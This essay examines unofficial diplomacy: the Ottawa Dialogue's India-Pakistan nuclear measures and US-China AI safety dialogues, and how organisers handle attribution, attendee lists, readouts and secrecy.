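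One participant said the proposal had not upset Indian officials, because members of the group had briefed them. The briefings had protected the generals from their government but not from the public. A participant said there was no controversy in Pakistan because members there had talked to journalists as well as officials beforehand. That may be part of the explanation, but India holds the glacier and had more to lose from a withdrawal, so the proposal was bound to be harder to defend there.

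### Advice from 2023

Guest and colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy about meetings where American and Chinese participants, mainly technical experts and none representing a government, would discuss catastrophic accidents with advanced AI. They advise more confidently on whether to disclose what participants said than on whether to disclose who attended or what to publish.

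Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule for attribution. They expect people to speak more freely under it, and note that a good proposal can become controversial if everyone knows who made it. But they concede that confidentiality may reduce accountability "in significant and harmful ways" and could do more harm than good in meetings between governments. They cite the Pugwash organisers' opinion that the rule was essential, and Paul Berg's opposite view that inviting the press made Asilomar's conclusions more legitimate. They suspect such legitimacy will usually matter less for AI dialogues.

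Guest and colleagues are unsure whether organisers should make **attendance** public. Keeping the names from the public makes it politically safer to come and stops one controversial guest from damaging everyone else's reputation, but it also denies participants public credit for working on safety. As a compromise, the organisers could name only the people who would benefit from publicity and say that the list is incomplete. Guest and colleagues don't think organisers could or should hide the names from governments. They argue that secrecy from the public can still help, because officials may avoid someone whom the public has attacked. The Johnson administration, for example, kept away from Pugwash because it feared appearing friendly with communist stooges.

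Finally, Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers consider publishing a readout, although they expect a dialogue to have most of its influence through private conversations. A readout could make the experts' worries common knowledge and direct money and researchers towards questions the participants couldn't answer. But they recognise that this advice conflicts with their advice on hiding participants' names, since a readout without names will attract less attention.

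The guide draws on three kinds of evidence. The first is comparable events, mainly Pugwash and Asilomar, though the writers did not search for them systematically. The second is two handbooks on unofficial diplomacy, which are mostly about ending violent conflicts. The third is the writers' own experience, though they admit they have had little with AI safety dialogues. They tell organisers to depart from the advice when the reasons for it don't apply. The guide is best treated as a set of sensible guesses.

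Later AI dialogues have hardly tested the advice on attribution, because nearly all of them followed it. A test would need similar meetings with different rules, or at least participants who had attended both kinds and could compare them. Organisers have made different choices about naming attendees, without obvious harm. The 2024 talks in Thailand kept most names private, while IDAIS publishes its signatories and a US-China dialogue on the digital economy listed all its delegates in 2025. These cases show only that some experts will come even if the organisers name them, since nobody has published a list of those who refused.

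Journalists and international organisations noticed the IDAIS statements, which fits the prediction that signatories' names attract attention. But the Chinese association that borrowed their wording had close ties to the signatories, so it did not need the publicity to learn of the statements.

### A consensus agreement without signatures

The digital economy dialogue held its eighth round in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025. The conveners promised participants off-the-record talks and then produced a nine-page text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). It ends with an unsigned list of eight Americans, led by the retired admiral Dennis Blair, and about twice as many Chinese delegates.

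The drafters attribute opinions to delegations, not individuals. They write, for example, that the Chinese side acknowledged that China's retaliatory controls on rare earth minerals could reduce its market share. A Chinese expert would take a real risk by publishing that sentence under their name alone, but any delegate can say someone else made the point. This is more informative than a readout that quotes "some participants", because readers learn which side made the concession.

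The text has three fairly specific requests on AI:

- The two countries should agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
- They should start talks on safety and security that focus on compatible ways to test models, which the delegates thought more realistic in the near term than uniform standards.
- Leading laboratories and safety experts from both countries should hold a high-level dialogue on losing control of AI.

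The delegates also explain that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so it does not match the American idea of "AI security". Guest and colleagues had warned that AI safety terms have different nuances in Chinese and English.

The agreement is less clear about what a delegate's name on it implies. It is dated October 2025 but mentions a deal over the app TikTok that came after the meeting, so somebody must have added to the text later. Readers can infer that the two delegations accepted the main recommendations, but not that every delegate approved the final wording or supports every point on subjects from computer chips to 6G. A sentence explaining how the delegates adopted the text would have settled this.

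The second request closely matches the exchange of testing methods that the US Treasury secretary said he expected in November 2026, but the match is weak evidence of influence. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua was a delegate and also belonged to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, so even if her ideas reached officials, nobody could tell which dialogue they came through. Officials also had their own reasons to discuss testing after Mythos.

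### The five Ottawa measures

The Ottawa Dialogue normally keeps its participants' names private, but it sometimes issues agreed texts with names attached. At its third round, in Copenhagen in June 2010, the members adopted a statement with five measures, which appear in Oneindia's *University of Ottawa organises Indo-Pak nuke ties discussion* (2010):

1. agree on a list of nuclear terms and their meanings
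2. keep nuclear weapons at the lowest possible alert level in peacetime
3. set up centres for exchanging nuclear notifications
4. begin official talks on how new technologies affect stability
5. add cruise missiles to the existing agreement on notifying each other of missile tests

In *Ottawa Dialogue*, Jacob (2010), one of the participants, published the names of the 16 people who had been in Copenhagen and listed two absent members separately, which stops readers from assuming that the whole group was there. The 16 included three former foreign secretaries and a retired admiral who had commanded India's nuclear forces. Jones told Rediff that he had deliberately recruited sceptics, which makes the group's agreement more informative than agreement among people who had always held the same view.

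The group went further the following year at Stanford University. Disarming Conflict's *The Mumbai attacks, South Asia's nuclear confrontation, and the "Ottawa Dialogue"* (2011), by an observer at that meeting, reports that the members called on both countries to eliminate short-range nuclear weapons and give up plans for missiles with several nuclear warheads. Pakistan was developing short-range weapons to counter India's larger conventional forces, so the Pakistani members had put their names to a recommendation that went against what their country was doing.

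Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center in Washington, called the Copenhagen list "indistinguishable" from lists that his own workshops had produced eight years earlier. The first of those workshops, in 2002, had endorsed 37 items of work for the two governments. Krepon had some reason to point out that his workshops came first, but his broader complaint was that experts had already done the preparatory work and neither government wanted the measures enough to act.

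He was largely right. According to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), the two countries had made no new nuclear confidence-building agreement since 2007 and had held no nuclear dialogue for about a decade. Their agreement on missile tests still left out cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and India's foreign secretary did not call his Pakistani counterpart to explain. A rule about planned tests would not have covered an accident, but the incident shows why the Ottawa group wanted better communication about these missiles.

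The Ottawa text is the easiest of these to judge because its measures were specific enough for their failure to be visible. The group did most of what an organiser could ask, meeting in private, including sceptics, agreeing on precise wording, putting senior people's names to the text and briefing officials. But this could not make up for the Indian and Pakistani governments' lack of interest. Some members may have changed a few officials' minds without producing an agreement, but there is no public sign that this affected policy.

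### A readout that nobody endorsed

On 3 December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought more than 20 specialists from over six countries to a closed workshop in Singapore on AI safety testing, held under the Chatham House Rule. The organisers wrote that their readout contained "some common views", but that readers should not assume participants endorsed the whole summary. This warning is clearer than anything in the digital economy text, but it also means that nobody can cite the readout, which does not show whether any Americans attended, as an agreement between American and Chinese experts.

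Most of the advice in the readout is general. Developers should set thresholds that trigger stronger precautions, for instance, but the readout gives no numbers. It is more interesting where it reports the participants' doubts. They thought formal testing standards might be premature. They had no consensus on whether to keep biological knowledge out of AI models, since doing so could also hold back useful research. One possible solution was to give access only to approved users. They also worried that punishing companies too severely for safety incidents would discourage them from reporting any. A signed statement would probably have left all of this out and endorsed responsible innovation in general terms.

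The readout's influence would be very hard to trace. At a summit in Seoul that May, AI companies had already promised to set risk thresholds, so a company that now publishes one may never have heard of the workshop. It would be a clearer sign of influence if a testing body set up one of the joint exercises proposed in Singapore and credited the meeting. Readouts of this kind may help participants remember what they discussed and help other specialists see which questions remain open, but they put almost no pressure on a government.

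### The case against secrecy

These designs help readers judge a text, but the public still can't hear the discussion. Unelected participants discuss weapons that could kill millions of people, then pass their ideas to officials. Jones has defended this approach, telling the University of Ottawa, "We try to feed our ideas into the process quietly," but citizens can't object to ideas they don't know about.

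Jones (2021), in *Paved with Good Intentions*, treats accountability and secrecy as two of the main ethical problems in unofficial diplomacy. Galipeau (2022), in *On the Ethics of Inclusion of Human Rights Abusers in Track Two*, reports Jones's view that accountability is especially difficult in Track 1.5 talks because they have to be secret. Dialogues vary so much that Jones would rather give practitioners questions to ask themselves, and a way to help one another answer them, than propose a fixed code. This could improve their judgement, but an organiser who answers such questions in private is still not accountable to anyone outside.

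Secrecy also hides who was left out of a dialogue. In CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (2021), Jones writes that Western experts ran the early dialogues for elite participants and excluded many other groups, notably women. Jacob's list of the people in Copenhagen appears to contain no women, which outsiders can notice only because he published it.

Although unofficial talks bind nobody and a government has to defend any policy it adopts, the public may also want to know whether the people who proposed a policy stood to gain from it. The digital economy agreement recommends permits for chips that do not threaten national security. Its list of delegates includes the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association and a vice president of an American technology trade group. Both know the subject and may well be right, but readers should know their affiliations when weighing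 the advice.

Organisers can disclose much without revealing what anyone said. Once the participants are safely home, they can nearly always announce that a meeting took place, and they can also name the funders. The University of Ottawa's *India–Pakistan experts agree on steps to lower nuclear tension* (2013) names the Danish foreign ministry and a centre at the US National Defense University as sponsors of one of the meetings behind a later agreement. An Indian critic could use the American connection to attack the talks, but the attack would be much stronger if the organisers had kept quiet about the connection and a journalist discovered it.

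Disclosing what governments knew is harder. One member of the Ottawa Dialogue told Christiansen that the group had neither an official mandate nor official acceptance. Another told him, "We are all here with the consent of our governments". Both may have been sincere, since consent can mean anything from an instruction to a lack of objection. By publishing the second answer, the organisers would have weakened the deniability that made the talks acceptable to officials.

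Too little disclosure causes trouble for governments as well. George Shultz recalls in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that as US secretary of state he worried that unofficial talks would confuse others about American policy. More than once, he had his staff tell a foreign government that the US government had nothing to do with a particular initiative. Organisers could reduce this confusion by stating publicly that no government had authorised the talks, if that was true, and that participants would brief officials on both sides. They could also give both governments the same written summary, so that each knew what the other had been told.

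A dialogue could go further and promise to open its records after a fixed number of years. This would eventually let the public judge the participants and give historians better evidence than memories and resemblances. But a five-year delay did not stop Federal Reserve officials from changing how they spoke. For scientists from rival states, a safe delay might be 30 years or more, by which time most of the people responsible would have retired or died.
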